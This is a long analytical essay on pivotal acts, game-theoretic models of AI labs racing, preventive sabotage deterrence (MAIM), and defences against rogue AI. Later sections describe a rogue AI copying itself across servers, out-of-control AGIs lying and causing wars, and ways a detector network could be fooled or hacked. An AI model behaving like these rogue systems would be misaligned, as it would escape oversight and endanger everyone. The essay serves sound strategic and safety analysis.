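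Yudkowsky asked who would monitor all the computers in Critch's example, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's version seemed milder only because it was vague. His questions are a fair test of any process that ends in worldwide enforcement. Dividing the work among twenty governments makes enforcement more legitimate, but a country that refuses inspection still faces force.

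Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, expected most safety to come from many ordinary forces rather than single decisive acts. Companies may want aligned AI because it works better, engineers may come to expect certain precautions of each other, and a good theory of alignment may spread because it helps people build better products. Kulveit understood the definition of a pivotal act to rule out even considering a programme with an 80 per cent chance of getting another 20 per cent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. It also discourages people from asking which small changes could together shift the whole field.

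Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, answered that he was happy for people to study processes but objected to making acts shameful to discuss. Even someone who thinks humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of needing a pivotal act should want people to be ready for that case, and they won't be if everyone who mentions it looks like a villain. He also warned that extra participants and procedures bring delay. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Bensinger feared that similar delays could cause a careful AI project to lose to a careless one.

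Kulveit gave planned pivotal acts about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave processes about the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. Neither had data that could change the other's mind. Kulveit thought they differed mainly in how smoothly they expected AI to progress. Bensinger denied starting from any general belief in sudden jumps, and said that AGI is an invention and that inventions start working at a particular time.

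Bensinger is right that people should be able to discuss whether a pivotal act is necessary, and Critch's argument doesn't count against this, since analysing a shutdown is different from hiring a team to carry one out. Another commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody founds a company to perform a pivotal act, but safety-minded people have a norm that whoever gets the chance takes it. The commenter didn't think this would speed up the race much. But rivals can predict what people who follow the norm will do. If they expect a forcible shutdown, they have reason to fear every lab whose staff accept the norm, including labs that never planned one.

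### Choosing an act for how others will anticipate it

quila's proposal starts from this point. If people's expectations of an act cause harm today, the expectations should count when someone chooses the act. The best act is then the one that saves the future while its anticipation creates the least hostility in the present.

The reasoning comes from functional decision theory, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) contrasts with the more familiar causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist takes the current situation as given and picks the action with the best effects. A functional decision theorist treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure, and considers that other people may have predicted that output and acted on it.

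In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a person is dying in the desert. A driver offers them a lift to the city for $1,000, which they can pay only once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to pay once safely in the city. They know this, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them to die. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver believes the promise.

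A small game shows how this applies to AI labs. A careful lab is ahead of its only rival, which decides now whether to work carefully or race. If the leader later gets a safe superintelligence, it decides whether to either shut the rival down or protect everyone while leaving the rival running. The payoffs are illustrative, with the leader's first in each pair.

| | Rival works carefully | Rival races |
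|---|---|---|
| **Leader later shuts the rival down** | 100, 0 | 50, 40 |
| **Leader later protects everyone** | 90, 80 | 40, 70 |

A shutdown is quicker and surer, so it is worth 10 points more to the leader whatever the rival has done. If the leader considers only what happens from then on, it will shut the rival down. A rival that foresees this will race, because racing earns it 40 points and working carefully earns it 0, and the leader ends up with 50. If the rival expects to be protected instead, it will work carefully, because that earns it 80 points and racing earns it 70, and the leader gets 90. The leader therefore gains 40 points overall by being the kind of lab that will give up 10 later, and there is less conflict long before anyone has a superintelligence.

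The result depends on what the rival wants. If racing against a kind leader were worth 85 to the rival instead of 70, it would race whatever it expected the leader to do, and the leader would lose 10 points by being kind. Real rivals may be close to this, since competition for the prize causes most of the racing in the baseline model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). quila also allowed for such rivals, noting that some people might object even to a superintelligence that left all peaceful work alone. quila suspected that they really minded losing their own importance to somebody else's success.

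### Promises, and rivals who cannot check them

In this game, an ordinary binding promise would work as well as functional decision theory. A leader who follows causal decision theory would sign one in advance, because the leader would give up 10 points and gain 40. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that causal decision theorists would bind themselves when they could. They object that this takes foresight and sometimes money, whereas a functional decision theorist can act as if the promise existed.

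Reputation is a weaker substitute. People usually keep their word partly because they will need others to trust them again. A lab whose superintelligence is about to settle the future may never need that trust, so its reputation restrains it least at the most important moment. Functional decision theory gives the leader a reason to keep its word even then, but its creators admit that it lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a fixed procedure had produced a different output.

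Labs already make public commitments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. A commenter on Critch's post went further and drafted a contract. Everyone who signed would stop trying to build AGI when the creators of the first AGI asked, and in return the creators would use it kindly towards them. But once the other signatories had stopped, nobody could make the creators keep their side.

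Rivals therefore have to judge whether the leader means what it says, and a lab that secretly planned a shutdown would have good reason to publish the same friendly statement. In the game, the rival works carefully only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the leader will be kind. Suppose it starts out at 50 per cent and can read the leader's intentions with 75 per cent accuracy. Even after reading them as kind, it is only 75 per cent confident, so it races anyway and the leader's policy makes no difference. If it starts out at 20 per cent, its reading has to be about 94 per cent accurate before it will work carefully. Modest transparency wouldn't be enough for this rival, although *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) suggests that the theory becomes relevant to people if their decisions are modestly transparent and modestly correlated.

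The rival also has to be predicting this particular leader. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a predictor, who models how someone reasons, from a statistical association that would stay the same whatever that person decided. A rival that fears every leading lab because it once read about burning GPUs isn't modelling anyone's policy, so one lab can't reduce that fear by becoming kinder.

A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought a lab's attitude shouldn't matter to rivals, because an aligned AGI would talk the lab out of an unwise shutdown or into a wise one. But this reassures only rivals who already believe that the lab's AI will be aligned and will give their interests some weight. Rivals who doubt either point have to go by what they know of the people in charge.

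Rivals do know something about a developer's plans. Critch expected a hostile plan to leak when staff changed jobs, and a sincerely kind policy could become known in the same way. If it stayed secret, it would not reassure rivals now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether developers can build AI models in a way that signals non-aggression. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments, but that would come too late for a rival deciding today whether to race. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Even a perfect count would not settle a rival's doubts, because a superintelligence able to protect every lab could presumably also shut them all down.

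## Models of racing and preventive attack

Critch argued informally that a planned shutdown makes rivals race and frightens them. Researchers have modeled both reactions mathematically. The models are too simple to predict what a particular lab or government would do, but they show how much the winner's intentions matter compared with other factors, such as the size of its lead.

### A race in which safety costs speed

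*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

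The number *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. Skimping gains a team very little when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to win, and every team drops all its precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own safety level.

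The case with two teams is easy to work out if each knows both capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth at most about *s* − *Δ* to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s* and the second team then gets 1 − *e*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The second team therefore holds back as long as

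*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or more simply *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1, and at that maximum the risk of disaster is 1 − min(1, *Δ*/*e*). This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the top team.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being overtaken. If it chose 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 by holding back and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The table also includes a much smaller lead.

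| Enmity | Risk of disaster if the leader is 0.2 ahead | Risk of disaster if the leader is 0.02 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

A rival that expects the winner to shut it down has more to lose from the winner's success than one that expects protection, so planning a gentler act seems to correspond to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They don't discuss pivotal acts, so this is an application of their model, not one of its results. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

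If the reading is right, a leader who is comfortably ahead can make the race completely safe by planning something gentle enough. A leader who is barely ahead can't, since the risk is still 90 per cent even at an enmity of 0.2. In this calculation, the second team's enmity limits the leader, so the leader's goodwill makes no difference unless the second team expects to benefit.

A promise to share the winnings might create that expectation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a clause that commits AI developers in advance to sharing extraordinary profits. Its payoff formula shows why a team might sign before it knows whether it will win. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and public capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.17 if enmity is 1 and 0.73 if enmity is 0.2. Some of the increase comes from losers minding less about losing, but most comes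 from fewer disasters.

### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same safety level, *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. In both cases 1 is the maximum. For two teams and *µ* = 1, their formulas give these average risks:

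| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows nothing gains only a slightly better chance of winning by slightly lowering its safety level, which is often not worth the risk. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions heavily to stay in front. Whether the race is safer when teams know every team's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on *µ*. Knowing every team's capability makes the race safer at an enmity of 0.5 or 0.2, but more dangerous at an enmity of 1 with *µ* = 2 (a 42 per cent risk, against 33 per cent when teams know only their own).

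This complicates quila's idea, which depends on rivals being able to tell what the leader intends. Knowing the leader's intentions can calm a race, but a lab that lets outsiders in to confirm its intentions will probably also reveal its capabilities, which can make the race more dangerous. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues noticed that teams which keep their capabilities secret find it harder to build trust.

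Extra teams usually make things worse too. When everyone knows all the teams' capabilities, the average gap between the best two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

### Later models and experiments

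Some of these results change when firms choose repeatedly rather than once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the danger of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance was always safest. This is probably because firms that choose repeatedly can hold back on condition that the other does, which requires seeing what the other is doing. In another 2026 model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry that splits into more firms devotes more of its resources to speed, which is consistent with the 2013 model's result on the number of competitors.

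*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the fact that others bear part of the danger, and the contest for the prize. A gentler plan would mainly reduce the third, by leaving the losers with more. A firm that is impatient or ignores the harm it might do to others would still hurry.

In some other models, unsafe developers bear the risk of an accident themselves. *To regulate or not* (2019) studies how safe and unsafe strategies spread through a population of developers, where the safe ones move more slowly and give up some of their payoff. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose in each round between safe development, which takes them one step forward, and unsafe development, which takes them one and a half. Unsafe development also has a higher immediate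 payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 but may suffer a setback.

In the experiment, falling behind drove players to develop unsafely, whereas in the 2013 model with public capabilities, a team far enough behind gives up and lets the leader be careful. The difference may come from the experiment's rules, under which a losing player gets none of the prize and isn't harmed by the winner's setback, so there is no reward for stepping back. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models followed more extreme policies than people did in a similar game, which matters if a lab plans to ask one for advice about its rivals.

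All of these models simplify heavily. The 2013 model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other team, and that teams can't share safety research, sign agreements or attack each other. Its biggest omission for pivotal acts is what happens after the first AI is built. In the model, if that AI is safe, everyone is safe, so there is no risk that another lab later builds an unsafe one, which is the risk a pivotal act is meant to remove.

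The gentler plan looks less good once the danger of a later unsafe AI is added back. With a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the chance that the first AI is safe, from 20 to 40 per cent. But if the gentle act fails to stop a later unsafe AI half the time, and the forcible act never fails, the two plans are equally likely to end well. (This leaves out how the rival would respond to the prospect of failure.) So lower enmity can make up for an act that works somewhat less reliably, but not for one that doesn't work.

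### Why a rival might attack first

A rival that is falling behind can also attack before the leader becomes too strong, even though both sides would usually be better off with a deal that avoids the destruction of war. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If they split what they both want roughly 80 to 20, each would get what it could expect from a war, without the losses.

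In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two reasons why even rational states might fight. One state may hide or exaggerate its strength and determination, and the other may then misjudge what terms the first will accept. Or both may know of a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

Preventive war belongs to the second kind. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but later it will be able to demand more, and nobody can hold it to the old terms. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model this happens even though both states fully understand each other's motives and would like to avoid the losses of war. The declining state fears that it will have to accept bad peace terms later, even if nobody ever invades it.

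Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with Austria's. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise wasn't worth making. Fearon claims that this problem made Germany much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

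Reputation also doesn't help if the loser might not survive. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter a betrayal by threatening to punish it later, because the victim would be dead.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large a shift in power must be to cause war. A rising state can give its rival everything today, but it can credibly promise to give up in the future only what it couldn't then take by force. If that adds up to less than the rival can get by fighting now, the rival fights. Suppose both states care a lot about the future, the winner takes everything, and war destroys a fraction *d* of what they are fighting over. The declining state then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys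 a fifth of the total, the threshold is 25 percentage points, so a state whose chance of winning was about to drop from 50 to 20 per cent would attack, but one facing a drop from 50 to 30 per cent would not.

If war destroys a third or more, a state with an even chance of winning won't attack, however far behind it expects to fall, because it has at most 0.5 to lose. A war between nuclear powers would probably destroy more than a third. Breaking into a data centre destroys far less, so a government that would never start a war over AI might still sabotage a data centre. Powell's model applies only loosely to sabotage, because in the model a war settles the matter for good, whereas a hacked lab can start again.

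The same reasoning applies to a promise of a gentle pivotal act. Take a rival for whom attacking now is worth 0.30. It expects 0.05 if the leader goes on to perform a forcible act and 0.35 if the leader promises a gentle one and keeps the promise. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the rival thinks the leader will keep the promise with probability *q*, it refrains from attacking only if

0.35*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.30,

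which means that *q* must be at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The rival would be better off under the kept promise than after its own attack, but it still attacks if it is only 80 per cent sure of the leader. The leader can reduce the amount of trust it needs in several ways, again with invented numbers:

| Situation | Attack now | Promise broken | Promise kept | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
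| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 83% |
| The leader promises much more | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 33% |
| The leader is harder to attack | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 17% |
| The rival keeps something the leader can't take back | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 67% |

The rival doesn't need to trust the leader at all if what it keeps is worth 0.30 or more. Fearon describes a similar practice in older European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. A leading lab could do this by sharing its technology, but the rival might then use that technology against it. Fearon's example of this danger is Finland, which refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in 1939, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more.

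A leader that sincerely intends to act gently may therefore still be attacked, because rivals may fear what it will be able to do, whatever it says it wants. An enforceable promise can help prevent this, as can a share of power that the rival already holds.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They expected states to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a superintelligence, by means that could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically destroying data centres. They proposed turning this danger into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

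Their argument depends little on whether the rival's superintelligence is safe. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, the rival can dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise that the AI was only for peaceful purposes. They are probably right that a promise alone would not be enough, so quila's gentler act would have to come with something more.

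Under MAIM, rivals can punish a project's owners for breaking a promise, as long as they can see the project and disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a ladder of increasingly serious responses, to inspect each other's data centres, and to avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that others take it as a drastic escalation. They name one activity that should trigger sabotage, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own.

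Critics doubted that states could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state wouldn't need to strike on that scale, because the most advanced projects depend on enormous, hot data centres that are hard to hide underground, on labs with poor security, and on fragile chip supply chains. That is plausible for now, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also predicts that deterrence would slow AI down but not stop it permanently.

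States would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the scheme assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the scheme in its current form doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. David Abecassis, who wrote it, also thought a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody has said exactly which attacks would bring retaliation. But outsiders would notice a blackout right away, and they might not notice a lab's AI systems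 taking over its research.

The threat of sabotage may also give a state little reason to stop its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses the project whether it obeys or carries on and is sabotaged. If there is any chance of avoiding sabotage, carrying on may look better. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This makes defiance less attractive, but only by threatening something worse than sabotage.

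Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford (in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because MAIM depends on disabling a project beforehand rather than retaliating afterwards. Mazarr sees this reliance on striking first as the scheme's worst feature. He thinks the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for the slightest sign of a breakthrough.

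Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Fearon's argument supports their reply, because it doesn't depend on anyone having announced a policy of sabotage. Still, a standing threat of sabotage gives each project a reason to hide and to finish quickly. Mazarr adds that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could prevent the attack. That state could then break its promises safely, because MAIM could no longer enforce them.

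Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, keep up in AI development and make their societies harder to harm. He admits that promises alone would achieve little because the two countries distrust each other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over either winning the race or slowing it down. Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving through many small and uneven steps, so that no single advance gives anyone a decisive lead. He accepts that leaders might think differently if they expected a single great threshold.

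The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants governments to hide, disperse and harden them, which makes an attack less attractive, so rivals need less trust in each other. But a rival that can no longer sabotage the leader has lost its means of holding the leader to a promise. It will also see the protection being built, so if it is going to attack at all, it has reason to do so before the work is finished.

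## Technical alternatives: defences, shared safety methods and faster research

A rival has less need to trust the leader if it receives protection the leader can't take back. An air filter that removes viruses keeps working even if its maker changes its mind, and so does software with no exploitable flaws. quila had this kind of protection in mind when suggesting that a superintelligence make the world robust while other labs kept working.

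People have proposed two other technical uses for a safe superintelligence that would not involve shutting down rival labs. It could find a safe way to build AI, which its operators would share with everyone, or it could help them upload researchers who would solve the remaining problems at enormous speed. None of these plans has to begin with destroying chips, though each may need force later.

### Critch's AI immune system

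In Critch's example of a safer world, the whole internet, including satellites and household gadgets, is much harder to hack, and a worldwide network of emitters can send out electromagnetic pulses, which wreck electronics, to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch offered this as a placeholder in an argument about who should make such a change. He asked readers to assume that it would be enough, and said it needed many more details. The example is still worth examining because many plans for protecting the world from AI also combine defences that make attacks fail with a system that finds and stops the attacker.

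Yudkowsky, replying under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten every system so that nobody could hack it, even by exploiting faults in the chips. He also asked who would monitor every computer and, among other things, whether the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would use AI drones to kill political leaders who objected. The questions are sarcastic, but the objection is serious. An emitter in Shanghai is useful only if someone can tell what the computers in Shanghai are running and may destroy them without asking their owners. That is much the same as the power to burn all GPUs, except that its holders would wait for a reason to use it.

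An engineer in the same discussion thought that non-nuclear pulses still came from explosive warheads, which would make the network a set of missiles on standby. A system based in the United States might then have to fire on China or Russia if a rogue AI seemed to be there, and a false alarm could lead to a missile attack on a nuclear power.

In November 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND explored what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considered a nuclear explosion at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. A Vox article about his work pointed out that current models already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself to any server it could reach. Stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of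 the internet, and a defence that responds this late would itself do much of the damage.

It would also have to identify the attacker correctly. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. An automatic system would have to settle this before any official had looked at it.

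### Can the detector protect itself?

Another participant asked the engineer whether a system that looks for rogue AI could itself be secure. Such a system would have to be large and complicated and take in data from all over the world, and systems like that are usually easy to hack.

The engineer thought people overestimated hackers. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads parts of a computer's memory so often that neighbouring bits change. Eight years after its discovery, the engineer knew of dozens of demonstrations by researchers but no real attack that used it. People can already build computers that are almost impossible to hack remotely. Such a computer does one job, runs code that nobody can rewrite, and accepts only encrypted messages of a fixed kind. Several copies can compare their results so that a fault in one doesn't matter.

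A detector can't be quite like this, because it has to read whatever a suspicious computer sends. The engineer's design tries to contain the danger:

1. A cluster of computers reads the traffic, and the only thing each can do is raise an alert.
2. A simple device attached to each computer sends the alert in a fixed format. Someone who hacks the computer can put false details in the alert but can't send anything else.
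3. Each computer also signals, perhaps 100 times a second, that it is still running, so a central machine notices if it crashes.
4. A person reviews every alert before anyone acts on it.

An attacker could still make a hacked computer report a rogue AI at a location the attacker chose, and hope the reviewer doesn't notice. Or the computer could keep reporting that all is well. The engineer noted that a detector too weak to recognise a rogue AI would look exactly the same, so the system can fail without anyone hacking it. Neither of them was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any particular behaviour. From outside, a rogue AI might look like a criminal, an intelligence agency or a researcher testing a network's security.

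The engineer's questioner then set out four possibilities. An imprecise detector would shut down every computer if it were quick to act, and would let a rogue AI through if it were slow to act. A precise detector that nobody updates requires its makers to have solved a very hard problem without testing the detector on the newest AI. If its makers keep it precise by updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people and machines that write the updates.

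Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms on this scale. If it watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a year. If it also caught one real rogue AI in that year, 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be false. A superintelligence could presumably design a much better detector than people can, but the detector would have to recognise an AI that might be nearly as capable as its designer. That AI could also prepare while it still looked like an ordinary project, for example by shielding some computers from the pulses or learning to fake the signal that an emitter has fired.

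### Attack and defence, domain by domain

The need for emitters depends on how well ordinary defences work. If a rogue AI cannot cause a catastrophe, nobody has to find it quickly. Researchers discuss this in terms of the offence–defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes as how much each side must invest to win. If protecting something costs ten dollars and destroying it costs one, attackers have the advantage.

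otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, estimated the balance in several domains. They used AI to help write the essay and called their estimates speculative, so the ratings below are a starting point for argument.

| Domain | Balance now | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Faster detection, and vaccines that spread from person to person |
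| Software | Moderately favours attack | Automatic discovery of flaws, and AI that copies itself | Proofs that code is correct, and automatic repairs |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda in huge quantities | Tools for checking claims and noticing manipulation |
| Physical infrastructure | Depends on the case | Better drones and new weapons | Surveillance, stronger buildings and lasers |

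Software is probably the best domain for a defender. The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, whereas defenders must fix them all. In testing for a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. But a defender with an independent 61 per cent chance of repairing each of ten flaws has less than a 1 per cent chance of repairing them all.

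The same publication gives the argument for defenders, which is that most attacks take several steps and the attacker can be detected at each one. An attack with ten steps and a 20 per cent risk of detection at each succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. However, an attacker who can make thirty such attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The defender therefore has to stop detected attackers from making more attempts, which again requires finding them.

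*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend computers in live contests. When defenders had to keep their services running as well as secure, their success rate didn't differ significantly from the attackers', which shows that attackers don't automatically win when both sides have the same tools and rules. Outside such contests, many organisations struggle with basic security, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that attacks could succeed within minutes, before a person responds. Security improvements by Apple or Google partly protect their customers, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes that many customers also run their own software, which they have to secure themselves.

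A superintelligence could improve computer security more than any human team could. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a program, but the number of flaws is finite, and an AI that could rewrite the program and prove the new version correct would remove the attacker's advantage. The recipient wouldn't have to trust the AI much, because a simple program can check the proof. However, the proof covers only what someone thought to specify, and it won't stop an employee from giving away a password. The larger difficulty is that someone has to install the new software. If a hospital refuses and the superintelligence installs it anyway, the superintelligence has broken into the hospital's computers, which is a forcible act in Critch's sense even if the repair is good.

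Defence is harder in biology, because a defender must protect eight billion bodies and can't rewrite them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was more hopeful in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He also imagined tiny air filters inside the body, and a system that automatically adjusts people's immune systems to each new pathogen.

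Buterin is right that forecasters shouldn't assume attackers will have extraordinary technology while defenders have only today's. His argument is even stronger in quila's case, where the defender has the most powerful AI. But building a factory on land you control is easier than getting every landlord on Earth to install a filter. A vaccine that spreads from person to person avoids the need for cooperation by reaching people who never agreed to take it.

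A defender also has to succeed in every domain where an attacker could cause a catastrophe. If three safeguards protect the same target and each independently stops 80 per cent of attacks, together they stop 99.2 per cent. But if an attacker could cause a catastrophe in any of five domains, and each is 90 per cent secure, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent. otto.barten and Martin call this the single domain theorem: attackers defeat the whole defence if they can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. Nuclear weapons are already one such domain. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes them as the biggest risk to defend against, and better software wouldn't stop an AI from persuading a government to use them.

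### Whether good AIs can stop bad ones

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs with enough power, and the good AGIs may lack the resources. In some cases, he argued, the only adequate defence would be to prevent the bad AGI from existing. In another post, quoted by a reader called Max Ra, he listed advantages that only an out-of-control AGI has. It can steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and it doesn't need agreement from many people who want different things.

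otto.barten and Martin worked out what obeying the law would mean for the defending AI. If it belonged to a private security company, it could do little outside its customers' computers. An AI working for the police could act only within one country and only after somebody had broken a law, and an attacker might take over by persuasion without breaking any. An AI working for an army could act abroad, but the other country might treat that as war. The defending AI would have advantages too, such as money, public trust and official help. It might also face AIs that are perfectly obedient to owners who want to take over.

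Byrnes considered three drastic remedies: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that doesn't submit to human correction, and building a huge defence system after an AI catastrophe. He didn't think any of them was likely. The first is a shutdown, and the second requires the kind of trust that limited tasks were meant to avoid.

Others expect defence to keep up with attack, because it has done so before. One forum essay points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without either hackers or defenders gaining a decisive advantage. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per capita varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-term trend. The essay suggests this is because every attacker also has something to defend. Hackers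 need secure computers of their own, and invaders have to hold the land they take.

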